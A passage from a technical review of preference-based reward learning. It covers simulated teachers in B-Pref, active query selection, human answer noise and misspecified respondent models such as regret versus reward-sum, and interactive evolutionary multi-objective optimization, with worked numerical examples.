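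Myopic represents a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65 per cent of the weight. Suppose that in one clip a robot earns 1 point per step for walking well for 40 steps, then stumbles and earns nothing for the last 10. In another clip it stands still for 40 steps, earning nothing, and walks well for the last 10. The true totals are 40 and 10, but Myopic scores the clips at 3.4 and 6.5 and picks the second every time it compares them. This bias may partly average out over many clips, because the same movement comes last in some and first in others.

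### Wrong answers and missing answers

Lee and colleagues tested two learning systems. PrefPPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method, trains the agent only on its recent behaviour. PEBBLE also reuses the agent's older experience, rescoring it whenever the learned reward changes. In both, the agent first practises without any questions and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips differ enough to compare. PEBBLE then received between 500 and 2,000 answers for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm.

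PEBBLE did better in most tasks, but the scores are now mainly of historical interest. It is more useful to know that both systems did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about Myopic.

On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle. For Equal, a likely reason is that Oracle always chooses one clip, even when the two differ by a hundredth of a point. Under the learner's Bradley–Terry model, a respondent would waver on such a close pair, so a firm answer implies a larger gap. An "equal" answer instead pulls the two estimated rewards together.

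Lee and colleagues also tried to make PEBBLE more tolerant of errors by softening each answer, so that the training target for the chosen clip was 0.95 instead of 1. This hardly helped, probably because softening barely reduces the influence of a mistaken answer. Suppose the learned reward puts clip A five points ahead of clip B and the respondent picks B. The slope of the training loss with respect to the estimated gap has a size of 0.99 under the plain model and 0.94 with softened answers. It drops to 0.11 if the model instead keeps every predicted probability at or above 0.05, because the model then treats the answer as a probable mistake.

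### Two respondents with the same error rate

B-Pref compares several query strategies on the four-legged robot. Uniform sampling draws pairs at random. Two strategies select pairs whose answers are uncertain. Entropy picks pairs on which the learned reward predicts close to a 50–50 answer, and disagreement picks pairs on which the predictions of three separately trained reward networks differ most. Coverage picks clips that are as unlike each other as possible, and two hybrids combine coverage with entropy or disagreement.

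Like volume removal, entropy gives two identical clips the top score, while disagreement gives them the lowest because all three networks make the same prediction. Entropy and disagreement still beat the other strategies in these experiments, and coverage did no better than uniform sampling. Lee and colleagues report one overall ranking and do not discuss whether it changes with the kind of error.

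There is good reason to think it could. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 pairs are near-ties. One respondent errs on 10 per cent of pairs, whether or not they are near-ties. The other guesses at random on near-ties and is always right on the rest, so also averages 10 per cent errors overall. The table shows what happens as a strategy picks more near-ties. The last two columns give the information per answer in bits, assuming the system initially considers both answers equally likely and knows how often the respondent errs on each kind of pair.

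| Near-ties among the questions | Wrong answers, even errors | Wrong answers, near-tie errors | Information, even errors | Information, near-tie errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (random choice) | 10% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 10% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.20 |

When questions are chosen at random, the respondent who errs only on near-ties is the better one to learn from. But a strategy that takes 80 per cent of its questions from the near-ties gets four times as many wrong answers from this respondent as the overall error rate suggests. If the system assumes that 10 per cent of answers are wrong on every question, it also becomes far too confident in its ranking of the near-ties. Those rankings matter less than others, but the system has used most of its questions on them.

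The entropy strategy selects pairs that are nearly tied under the learned reward. At first, these may overlap little with the pairs the respondent finds hard. As the learned reward improves, the overlap grows and the share of wrong answers rises.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based strategies drew more "equal" answers from Equal than the other strategies did, which is direct evidence that they find the respondent's near-ties. The robot still learned to walk better with these strategies. But Equal marks near-ties as equal, whereas Stoc would have answered many of the same questions almost at random. The strategies' advantage should therefore be smaller with Stoc than with Equal, and comparing the two would directly test the worked example.

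### What later experiments add

Zhou and Biyik compared query strategies using a respondent like Stoc that answered 5 to 15 per cent of questions wrongly. They used 12 datasets of robot behaviour and 60 questions per run, and measured how well the learned reward predicted further answers. Information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

How much active selection helped depended on how the system represented its uncertainty. An ensemble of five networks learned much faster from questions chosen by information gain than from random ones. Zhou and Biyik's own method, which was more accurate, did about equally well either way. Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy didn't help either of the two most accurate methods. B-Pref's ranking therefore doesn't carry over to every learner, though B-Pref ran a different test, which measured how well an agent walked.

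Li and colleagues tested errors on pairs that the learned reward rated almost equal. These errors led to a lower average score than uniform errors in 19 of 24 comparisons, including all 12 on robot-arm tasks, though scores again varied widely between runs.

The filter in their main method helps to explain this. It treats an answer as suspect if its surprise, minus the logarithm of the probability predicted by the learned reward, is high. If the predicted probability of A is 95 per cent, an answer of B has a surprise of 3.0 and an answer of A only 0.05, so the filter can detect a mistaken B. If the prediction is 50–50, both answers have a surprise of 0.69 and the filter can't distinguish them. On one running robot, at least one method without a filter beat the filtering method in 94 per cent of cases.

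These comparisons may understate the problem. Li and colleagues fixed the share of wrong answers in advance, at 10 per cent in one condition, whatever the pattern of errors. In the worked example, the share rises when the strategy favours near-ties.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as respondents. An agent had to balance a pole, and scores closer to zero were better. The smallest model got 46 per cent of comparisons wrong, mostly between images that looked alike, but the agent scored −201 with its answers, compared with −2,237 when uniform errors were equally frequent. A larger model was wrong 7 per cent of the time, and the agent did worse with its answers (−158) than with uniform errors (−22). That result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence that patterned errors do more harm than uniform ones at low rates.

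Other papers apply the five flaws of B-Pref's simulated teachers differently. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every question at once, which is closer to how a real person answers than applying one at a time, but makes it harder to tell which flaw harmed the learning. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to a system in which people approve or disapprove of behaviour instead of comparing clips.

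A large amount of data can make up for errors like Stoc's. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 simulated answers differed from the error-free ones, yet performance roughly followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts. That experiment used a fixed stream of comparisons, so wrong answers could not affect later questions. Some human data look much worse than anything in B-Pref. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports two datasets in which people's answers contradicted the programmed reward 55 and 60 per cent of the time. Random answers would contradict it about 50 per cent of the time, so these people were probably judging by something other than that reward.

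### Choosing whom to ask

If several people answer questions and some are more reliable than others, the system can choose whom to ask as well as which pair to ask about. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each respondent their own $\beta$ but assumes they all share the same weights. For each pair, the system works out how accurate its posterior would be, on average, after an answer from each respondent, and asks the person whose answer would improve it most.

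Asking someone who sometimes errs is often better than asking the most reliable person, because only answers from someone who sometimes errs carry information about the size of the gap between two options. The following table shows how much information one answer gives in two situations. In the first, the system knows that the options differ by 2 points but not which is better. In the second, it knows which is better but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2 points. Both possibilities are equally likely in each case.

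| Respondent's β | Which option is better? (bits) | How large is the gap? (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Never wrong | 1 | 0 |

It therefore makes sense to ask reliable respondents first and less reliable ones later. The system did this in Barnett and colleagues' simulation, which had 21 respondents with $\beta$ between 0 and 4 and three weights describing taste in restaurants. After 100 questions, it had learned the weights more accurately than systems that always asked the most reliable respondent or picked one at random. Barnett and colleagues warn against using volume removal to choose respondents, because a higher $\beta$ removes more volume without necessarily making the estimate more accurate.

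However, the pairs in this simulation were random. If the system can also choose the pair, it can learn the size of a gap from a reliable respondent by asking them to compare an option with others of known value, as in a binary search. Each answer can provide up to 1 bit, much more than the 0.11 bits in the table. The benefit of asking less reliable people also disappears if they err like the Mistake teacher, whose error rate is the same for small and large gaps.

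*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method that chooses the question and the respondent together. In one simulation, choosing the question mattered much more than choosing the respondent. The mean squared error of the estimated reward was 0.61 when the method chose both, 0.66 when it chose only the question and 1.14 when it chose only the respondent.

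*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) tests a system that, at each step, either recommends a conference to a student or asks one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant, so each question takes the place of a recommendation. The system earned more reward when it chose the professor than when the professor was picked at random, and with random picks it typically failed to find the best conference. But the choice was easy, because one professor answered at random and another had a $\beta$ of 0.01, which means being right 51.7 per cent of the time even when the relevance scores differ by 7 points. The result shows that avoiding useless respondents helps, but it is weaker evidence about choosing among fairly good ones.

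### Estimating who is reliable

Barnett and colleagues assume that the system knows every respondent's $\beta$, while Freedman and colleagues describe a way to estimate it from answers. Doubling all the weights and halving every $\beta$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the system can only learn how reliable people are relative to one another, unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards.

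Small errors in these estimates are not always serious. *Dual Active Learning* added random amounts of up to 3 to the $\beta$ values its system used to choose questions and respondents, and performance remained stable. However, it tested only overestimates. A more basic problem arises when respondents share the same blind spot.

Suppose three people answer the same questions, and person $i$ errs with probability $e_i$, independently of the others and equally often on every question. If $q_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which $i$ and $j$ agree, then

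$$2q_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j).$$

With three people, the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to work out each person's error rate without knowing any correct answers. For example, if the first two agree on 82 per cent of questions and each agrees with the third on 66 per cent, the error rates are 10 per cent for the first two and 30 per cent for the third.

Now suppose the first two people overlook the same half-hidden object and so get the same 20 per cent of questions wrong, while the third person is always right. The first two agree on everything, and each agrees with the third on 80 per cent of questions. The formula gives error rates of 0, 0 and 20 per cent, which attributes all the errors to the only person who made none. If the system then asks only the first two, their answers will never contradict each other, and it will lose its only evidence that they are wrong.

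## Experiments with real people: when the model of the respondent is wrong

B-Pref's simulated respondents make different kinds of mistakes, but all of them judge a clip by the rewards the robot collects in it. Most learning systems assume that people do the same. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption with human participants and found that a different rule predicts their answers better. A person who follows that rule without error can still mislead the system.

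### Two ways to judge a clip

The reward-sum model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward within each clip and ignores what happens afterwards. The regret model measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing in the task depends on chance, the regret of a clip that starts in position $s_0$ and ends in position $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big),$$

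where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from position $s$. Perfect behaviour has a regret of zero. The probability of preferring clip A follows from the usual formula, with B's regret minus A's regret as the gap.

The two models can predict opposite answers. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. Arriving earns 50 points, and each other move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. The first three cells of the best route are brick. In clip A, the van drives over those three cells, and in clip B, it drives three cells in the opposite direction on ordinary road.

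| Clip | Reward in the clip | Most it can still collect | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the bricks, towards the destination | −6 | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| B: on ordinary road, away from it | −3 | 39 | 36 | 6 |

The reward-sum model gives a 95 per cent chance that a person prefers B, because B costs less. The regret model gives a 99.8 per cent chance that they prefer A.

The models agree if both clips start in the same position and run until the task ends, because no reward is then left to collect. MORAL compares whole runs, so this problem should affect it less than it affects systems that show short clips, such as those in B-Pref.

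### What people preferred

Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them to drive a van like the one in the example. The 10-by-10 map also had coins, roadblocks and sheep, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50 points and ended the run. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, and discarded "can't tell" answers. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

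Because the researchers had taught everyone the rewards, they could check what each model predicted. The average log loss was 0.69 for coin tosses, 0.62 for the reward-sum model and 0.57 for the regret model, which means the three gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 50, 54 and 57 per cent. The regret model fit best but still left much unexplained. One likely reason is that, although bad driving was easy to spot on the map, the best route was hard to find, so people could not always judge how far a path fell short of it.

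In a further check, Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs of paths with the same difference in reward. People still tended to choose the path that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. They were therefore considering something the reward-sum model leaves out.

The choice of model also affected what the system learned. With about 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the other model. With about 180 or more, both models' rewards always did, although the regret model's usually scored slightly higher.

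However, the researchers collected a second batch of answers solely to improve the reward-sum model's performance, and without that batch the model did worse than a van moving at random. This is because adding a constant to the reward for every move changes the totals of two equally long paths by the same amount, so comparing such paths cannot determine the constant. If the system wrongly learns that each move gains a point instead of losing one, the van maximizes its learned reward by never reaching its destination. Pairs in which one path ends early can reveal the mistake, but the system has to ask about them.

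### Why more answers may not help

Suppose a system is unsure whether brick costs 2 and ordinary road costs 1, which is true, or the reverse. The person judges by regret and picks clip A. The reward-sum model gives this answer a probability of 5 per cent under the true costs and 95 per cent under the swapped ones, so the answer multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped costs by about 20. After three such answers, a system that started with even odds favours the swapped costs by about 8,000 to 1. If it assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues do, the odds are still about 900 to 1.

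Selecting questions by information gain does not prevent the system from asking this one. The two candidates predict opposite answers with high confidence, so the question scores 0.72 bits and appears both easy and informative. The person does find it easy to answer, but the system interprets the answer incorrectly.

As the number of answers grows, random errors have a different effect from errors caused by a wrong model of the respondent. The table shows the chance that most answers to one kind of question are wrong in two cases. In the first, 15 per cent of answers are wrong at random, which corresponds to the highest noise level in the MORAL experiment. In the second, the person follows a rule that produces answers the system counts as wrong 60 per cent of the time.

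| Number of answers | Random errors (15% wrong) | Different rule (60% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 75% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 98% |

Symmetric random errors average out, but when respondents choose by a different rule from the one the model assumes, each further answer tends to raise the probability the system assigns to the wrong weights.

In practice, a system asks many kinds of question. With enough answers, the posterior concentrates on the weights that minimise

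$$\sum_q \pi(q)\, D\big(P_{\text{person}}(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q, w)\big),$$

where $\pi(q)$ is the share of questions of type $q$ and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person answers and how the model predicts they will answer. If the model is right, the true weights make every term zero, so any mix of questions that tests all the objectives leads to the same result. If the model is wrong, there may be no weights that fit every type of question, and the mix determines which weights fit best.

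For example, suppose the system also asks about complete journeys, and each of those answers favours the true costs by a factor of 20. The system then settles on the swapped costs if more than half of its questions are about short clips like A and B, and on the true costs if fewer than half are. The query strategy can therefore change which weights the system settles on, as well as how quickly it settles.

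### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers instead of the model. They tested three interventions on the same kind of van task. The first displayed each path's score or regret next to it. This can't be done in real use, because the system doesn't know the rewards, but it shows how far people can be influenced. The second trained people to calculate either score or regret, using practice questions with feedback. The third changed only the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

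The table shows the share of answers that matched the option each model rates higher. Each group had about 40 people in the first experiment and 9 or 10 in the others.

| Intervention | Target model | Match without intervention | Match with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Reward sum | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Reward sum | 53.7% | 75.5% |
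| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different task | Reward sum | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Reward sum | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's answers matched the reward-sum model only 49 to 60 per cent of the time. A simulated respondent who follows the model but answers at random 30 per cent of the time would match it 85 per cent of the time. Most noise experiments therefore assume much closer agreement with the model than these participants showed.

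Displaying the quantities and training people both had large effects. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for the reward-sum model. In a version of the task with random teleportation, rewording did not significantly increase agreement with either model it was meant to promote. The significance tests treat each answer as independent, although each person gave dozens, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

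Training for the regret model did not carry over to a new task in which people steered a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because these participants found it harder to focus than those who had learned to add up rewards. But their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 in the other group. The researchers also point out that untrained people already followed the regret model fairly closely in the new task, which left little room for improvement.

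Training people changes their answers but not the learner's model, which remains wrong for anyone who has not been trained. Closer agreement between the answers and the model also does not guarantee better learning. People trained on reward sums gave answers that fit the model much better, yet the rewards learned from their answers led to good driving less often than the rewards learned from untrained people's answers. The randomly generated paths seldom included the early endings that the reward-sum model needs. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about paths that ended early.

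Training may also teach people to ignore something they care about. The reward-sum group was told not to choose a path just because the van might score more later. Afterwards, these participants rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the regret group. In principle, ignoring the future is harmless here, because the researchers had defined the score and the system can work out for itself where a path leads. With a household robot, nobody has a list of everything the person values, so it is much harder to tell whether the training has corrected a bad habit or made people disregard a good reason for their choice.

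### How much a wrong model costs

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where the system infers the reward by watching what a person does.

Hong and colleagues construct a worst case for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations. A hypothetical person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions in every situation, but the squared error in the learned reward parameters is more than half of the largest error possible. This happens because the person is very likely to take exactly the recorded actions but very unlikely to take almost identical ones. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

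They also prove a more encouraging result. If $\tilde\theta$ are the learned reward parameters, $\theta^*$ the true ones, $\tilde\pi$ the model and $\pi^*$ the person's actual behaviour, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Halving the divergence between the person and the model halves the upper bound on the error. The main condition for this bound is that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least $c$ everywhere, for both the person and the model. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes them to switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example that violates it.

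The theorem does not cover comparisons, but a similar guarantee would fail for MORAL once the delivery agent had stopped cleaning. The questions would then add no curvature for the cleaning weight, so $c$ would be zero in that direction and the error would no longer be bounded.

Even where the guarantee holds, it can be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence for people who care less about future rewards than the model assumes. With five possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.8 for the person and 0.9 for the model, the limit is 50. The divergence between a person who picks A 95 per cent of the time and a model that gives that choice a 5 per cent chance is only about 2.65. The result shows that a smaller bias lowers the limit, but it is little help in predicting the size of the actual error.

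To test this with human data, the researchers had ten people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then had a learner infer the pad's position from the imitator's behaviour. As the researchers changed the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitator, the error in the inferred position shrank. This is a favourable test because the learner had to find only one number and each change brought the model closer to the truth. Improving a model in one respect while leaving other errors in place might not help as reliably.

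In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), modelling the person wrongly harmed learning much more than irrational behaviour did when the learner modelled it correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to consider. A learner that assumes the person plans far ahead concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger. A learner that knew about the short-sightedness would not draw this conclusion.

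A wrong model does not always lead to bad behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the system interprets their answers as comparisons of summed reward. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the system then learns how much worse each move is than the best move available in the same position. A van that follows these scores can still drive well, but the system needs a separate score for every move in every position. A system with only a few trade-off weights cannot represent all these scores, so it learns the wrong weights, as in the example with the bricks.

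### How often people contradict themselves

Random noise would model people's errors better if those errors were mostly momentary. Asking the same question twice is one way to check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, where one response in each pair used stored information about them. Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. They were consistent 74 per cent of the time where they had originally called one response much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, chance could explain this difference, but the Bradley–Terry model does predict more inconsistency on close calls.

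These figures can be converted into error rates by assuming that a person gives their usual answer with probability $q$ each time, independently. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement of 68 per cent implies $q = 0.8$, so 20 per cent of answers depart from the person's usual choice. In the MORAL experiment's terms, this corresponds to 40 per cent random answers, more than Peschl and colleagues tested. The estimated error rate may be somewhat too high, because a switch to "about the same" also counts as a disagreement.

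Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked two existing datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale for contradictions by comparing pairs of ratings that the same person had given to identical or similar items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

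People with more contradictions in their answers rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is skewed in one direction rather than spread evenly around a common average. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, though, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

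Other judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which response is better, since it doesn't require people to trade off one quality against another.

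Asking people to confirm their answers may not catch many mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' choices between texts, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed.

A respondent can have a high consistency score even when the model of how they choose is badly wrong. For example, a person may consistently judge every path by regret while the model assumes they use some other criterion.

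### Fatigue, order and practice

People also change during a session. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, one method required 153 comparisons of robot settings. Participants completed only about 41 before a 30-minute limit and became severely fatigued. The study measured the burden on participants but did not test whether their later answers were worse.

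The time and effort each question takes matter as well as the number of questions. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people each compared 40 pairs of game-controller vibrations, chosen by information gain. They took less than 13 minutes on average and rated the workload at 3.7 out of 20. Each question took about 19 seconds, less than half as long as for the participants who compared robot settings.

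On average, the system then predicted 92.3 per cent of each person's answers to four further questions. These questions were fairly easy by design, because most compared the vibration the system rated best with one it rated clearly lower. In a harder test, people adjusted the vibration by hand to find their favourite, which the system ranked above only 81 per cent of all possible vibrations on average.

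Participants also said how sure they were of each answer, and the system gave sure answers more weight. This helps if people know when they are guessing, but makes the problem worse if they are confidently wrong, because the system treats an answer marked "very sure" as almost free of error. Zhang and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same during the session, and acknowledge that their model leaves out fatigue, careless answers and learning.

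Earlier options can also affect how people see later ones. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants gave the first robot they saw an average rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35. A robot designed to be cute got a higher cuteness rating when it came second, while an ordinary robot got a lower one, which suggests that people judged the second robot by comparing it with the first. The differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings. If the effect is real, it matters for active learning, because the questions the system chooses determine what people have seen before they answer the next one.

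People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they considered desirable.

### Where random noise is a fair test

Random-answer noise is a good model of lapses, such as pressing the wrong button or looking away, as long as they are equally likely on every question. It can also represent some systematic errors if the system shuffles the order of the options. Suppose a person picks the first option on one question in five, whatever it is. A system that always puts the faster robot movement first will overestimate how much the person values speed, but if it shuffles the order, the habit has exactly the same effect as random-answer noise with $p = 0.2$. Shuffling does not help with habits that depend on the content of the options, such as judging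 by regret.

Random noise also helps test whether a learner can recover from an isolated mistake and how many extra questions it needs to do so. Strict elimination cannot recover from such a mistake.

How robust a learner looks to wrong answers also depends on what the experimenter measures. Wu corrupted the answers used to train reward models and found that the strength of the reward signal fell by half when between a sixth and a third of the answers were wrong. But the standard measure, the share of comparisons the model predicts correctly, hardly changed.

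A more demanding simulation would pair a respondent who judges by regret with a learner that assumes people compare summed rewards, and would test both active and random questions. Because the experimenter would still know the true weights, they could check whether the learner settles on wrong weights more often with active questions than with random ones.

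## Interactive evolutionary optimization: a search that narrows around the wrong region

A car designer who wants a light vehicle that also protects its passengers has to trade weight against safety. Engineers often solve such problems with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines a population of designs and discards the worst. An interactive version pauses occasionally for the respondent to compare designs, then concentrates the population on the kind of design the answers favour. Like MORAL, whose queries come from its agent's own runs, it can end up limiting its queries to outcomes from the wrong part of the Pareto front, even if every answer is right.

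### Why the population narrows

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, discards dominated designs first and then thins out designs that are very similar, so its population spreads over the whole front. This works less well with four or five objectives, because almost every design beats every other on at least one of them. Hardly any designs are dominated, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing between them.

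The respondent's answers can supply that reason by identifying a region of interest, the part of the front that the system predicts will contain the respondent's favourite design. Quadt and colleagues use this region when selecting which designs survive. Their algorithm still sorts by domination first, then favours designs in the region that the answers rank highest, and uses variety as the last criterion.

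They demonstrate it on a car design problem with three objectives: low weight, low deceleration in a crash and little intrusion into the cabin. After 12 answers from a simulated respondent, the population had gathered in a small region around that respondent's favourite design. Under the learned rules, the best cars had less than 0.07 metres of intrusion and weighed at least 1,676 kilograms. The weight rule emerged even though the respondent did not want a heavy car, because heavier designs on the Pareto front are safer and the system had learned to search for designs that make this trade-off.

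### From three answers to a region

The preference model is a decision tree that divides the space of objective values into boxes, called leaves, and ranks them. To decide where to split, the system gives each possible threshold a score,

$$S = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\right|.$$

For each of the $N$ comparisons, $Z_i$ is +1 if the preferred design lies above the threshold and the rejected one below it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if both lie on the same side. A threshold scores high if it separates preferred designs from rejected ones.

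Quadt and colleagues illustrate this with a test problem that has two objectives to be minimized. Three designs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on the first objective. The respondent prefers 0.4 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.8, and 0.2 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.3 gives these comparisons values of +1, 0 and −1, which cancel out. A threshold of 0.6 gives them values of 0, −1 and −1, for a score of 2/3, so the tree splits there first. The only comparison left within a leaf is 0.4 against 0.2, which leads to a second split at 0.3. The region of interest is the leaf between 0.3 and 0.6.

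The system then estimates each leaf's value and the uncertainty in that estimate, using Bayes' rule and a model in which respondents sometimes err. A leaf that ranks low after one answer can therefore rise again after later answers.

The first round of questions is random. Later, the system favours pairs in which the better option has a high expected value. Suppose the system knows precisely that the best leaf has a value of 1.0. A second leaf has an estimated value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a third has an estimated value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Pairing the best leaf with the second gives an expected maximum of about 1.00, and pairing it with the third gives about 1.20. The system asks about the third leaf because its value could be much higher than the estimate.

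This rule alone would never compare two designs from the same leaf, since the model gives both the same value. Quadt and colleagues therefore add a bonus for questions that could help split the best leaf further. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the size of the bonus, and raising it shifts the search from exploring other leaves towards refining the current region.

Active selection of this kind is still unusual. Of 21 interactive methods that Quadt and colleagues list, three use active learning and eight choose questions at random. Several others always ask about the designs that currently look best. Quadt and colleagues warn that this risks ending in a local optimum.

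### Losing the best design to a correct answer

Many of these experiments use simulated respondents with a Chebyshev utility, which judges a design by its worst weighted shortfall:

$$u = \max_i\; w_i\,|f_i - z_i|.$$

Here $f_i$ is the design's value on objective $i$, $z_i$ is the ideal value and $w_i$ is the weight. The result is a disutility, so lower is better. A respondent who judges designs this way likes balanced ones, because doing very well on one objective can't make up for doing badly on another.

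In the test problem from the worked example, the second objective on the Pareto front equals one minus the square root of the first. The table shows how a respondent with weights of 0.46 and 0.54, and an ideal of zero on both objectives, would judge some designs from that front.

| First objective | Second objective | Disutility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.486 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.369 |
| 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.193 |
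| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.230 |
| 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.253 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.455 |

Suppose the system has compared only the two extremes, 0.01 and 0.99. The respondent dislikes both but correctly picks 0.99 as slightly better. The tree splits halfway between them, at 0.50, and ranks the upper half first. Once the population has moved there, the best design it can contain is at 0.50, which is 19 per cent worse than the one at 0.42.

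Later questions will not reveal the problem if they are drawn only from the population. Above 0.5, the respondent always prefers the design with the lower first objective, so the region shrinks towards 0.5 and the answers are all consistent. The eliminating system that was stuck at 0.5 behaved the same way after a wrong answer, but here the respondent has made no mistake. A wrong answer to the first question would have been better, because the favourite design is in the lower half. The error comes from the tree, which treats a preference for one bad extreme over another as evidence about everything in between.

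Actual mistakes can have the same effect. If the respondent in the three-design example wrongly prefers 0.2 to 0.4, the tree still has the same three leaves but ranks the leaf below 0.3 first. The population then moves away from the middle of the front, where the respondent's favourite design is.

Quadt and colleagues keep an archive of designs from the whole front, with twice as many designs as the population, which offers some protection. If the respondent compares an archived design at 0.42 with one at 0.55, the answer contradicts the learned region. But if the archived design is at 0.10, the respondent prefers 0.55, and that answer reinforces the wrong half. The algorithm picks designs at random within a leaf, so the archive makes a correction possible but doesn't guarantee it.

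### What narrowing cost without any noise

Quadt and colleagues tested their method on standard benchmark problems with two to five objectives. The simulated respondents had various utilities and always answered according to them. They answered four rounds of questions, with one comparison per objective in each round. Problems with four objectives therefore had 16 questions, and they used a population of 96 designs.

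They compared their method with two others. One also chooses its questions actively, and learns the respondent's preferences with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is hard to inspect. After each round it focuses on a narrow region around the best design found so far. The other, DT-EMOA, also learns a decision tree, but from the differences between designs. It randomly selects which designs to show the respondent. The table compares the median disutility of each method's final population with that of NSGA without any questions.

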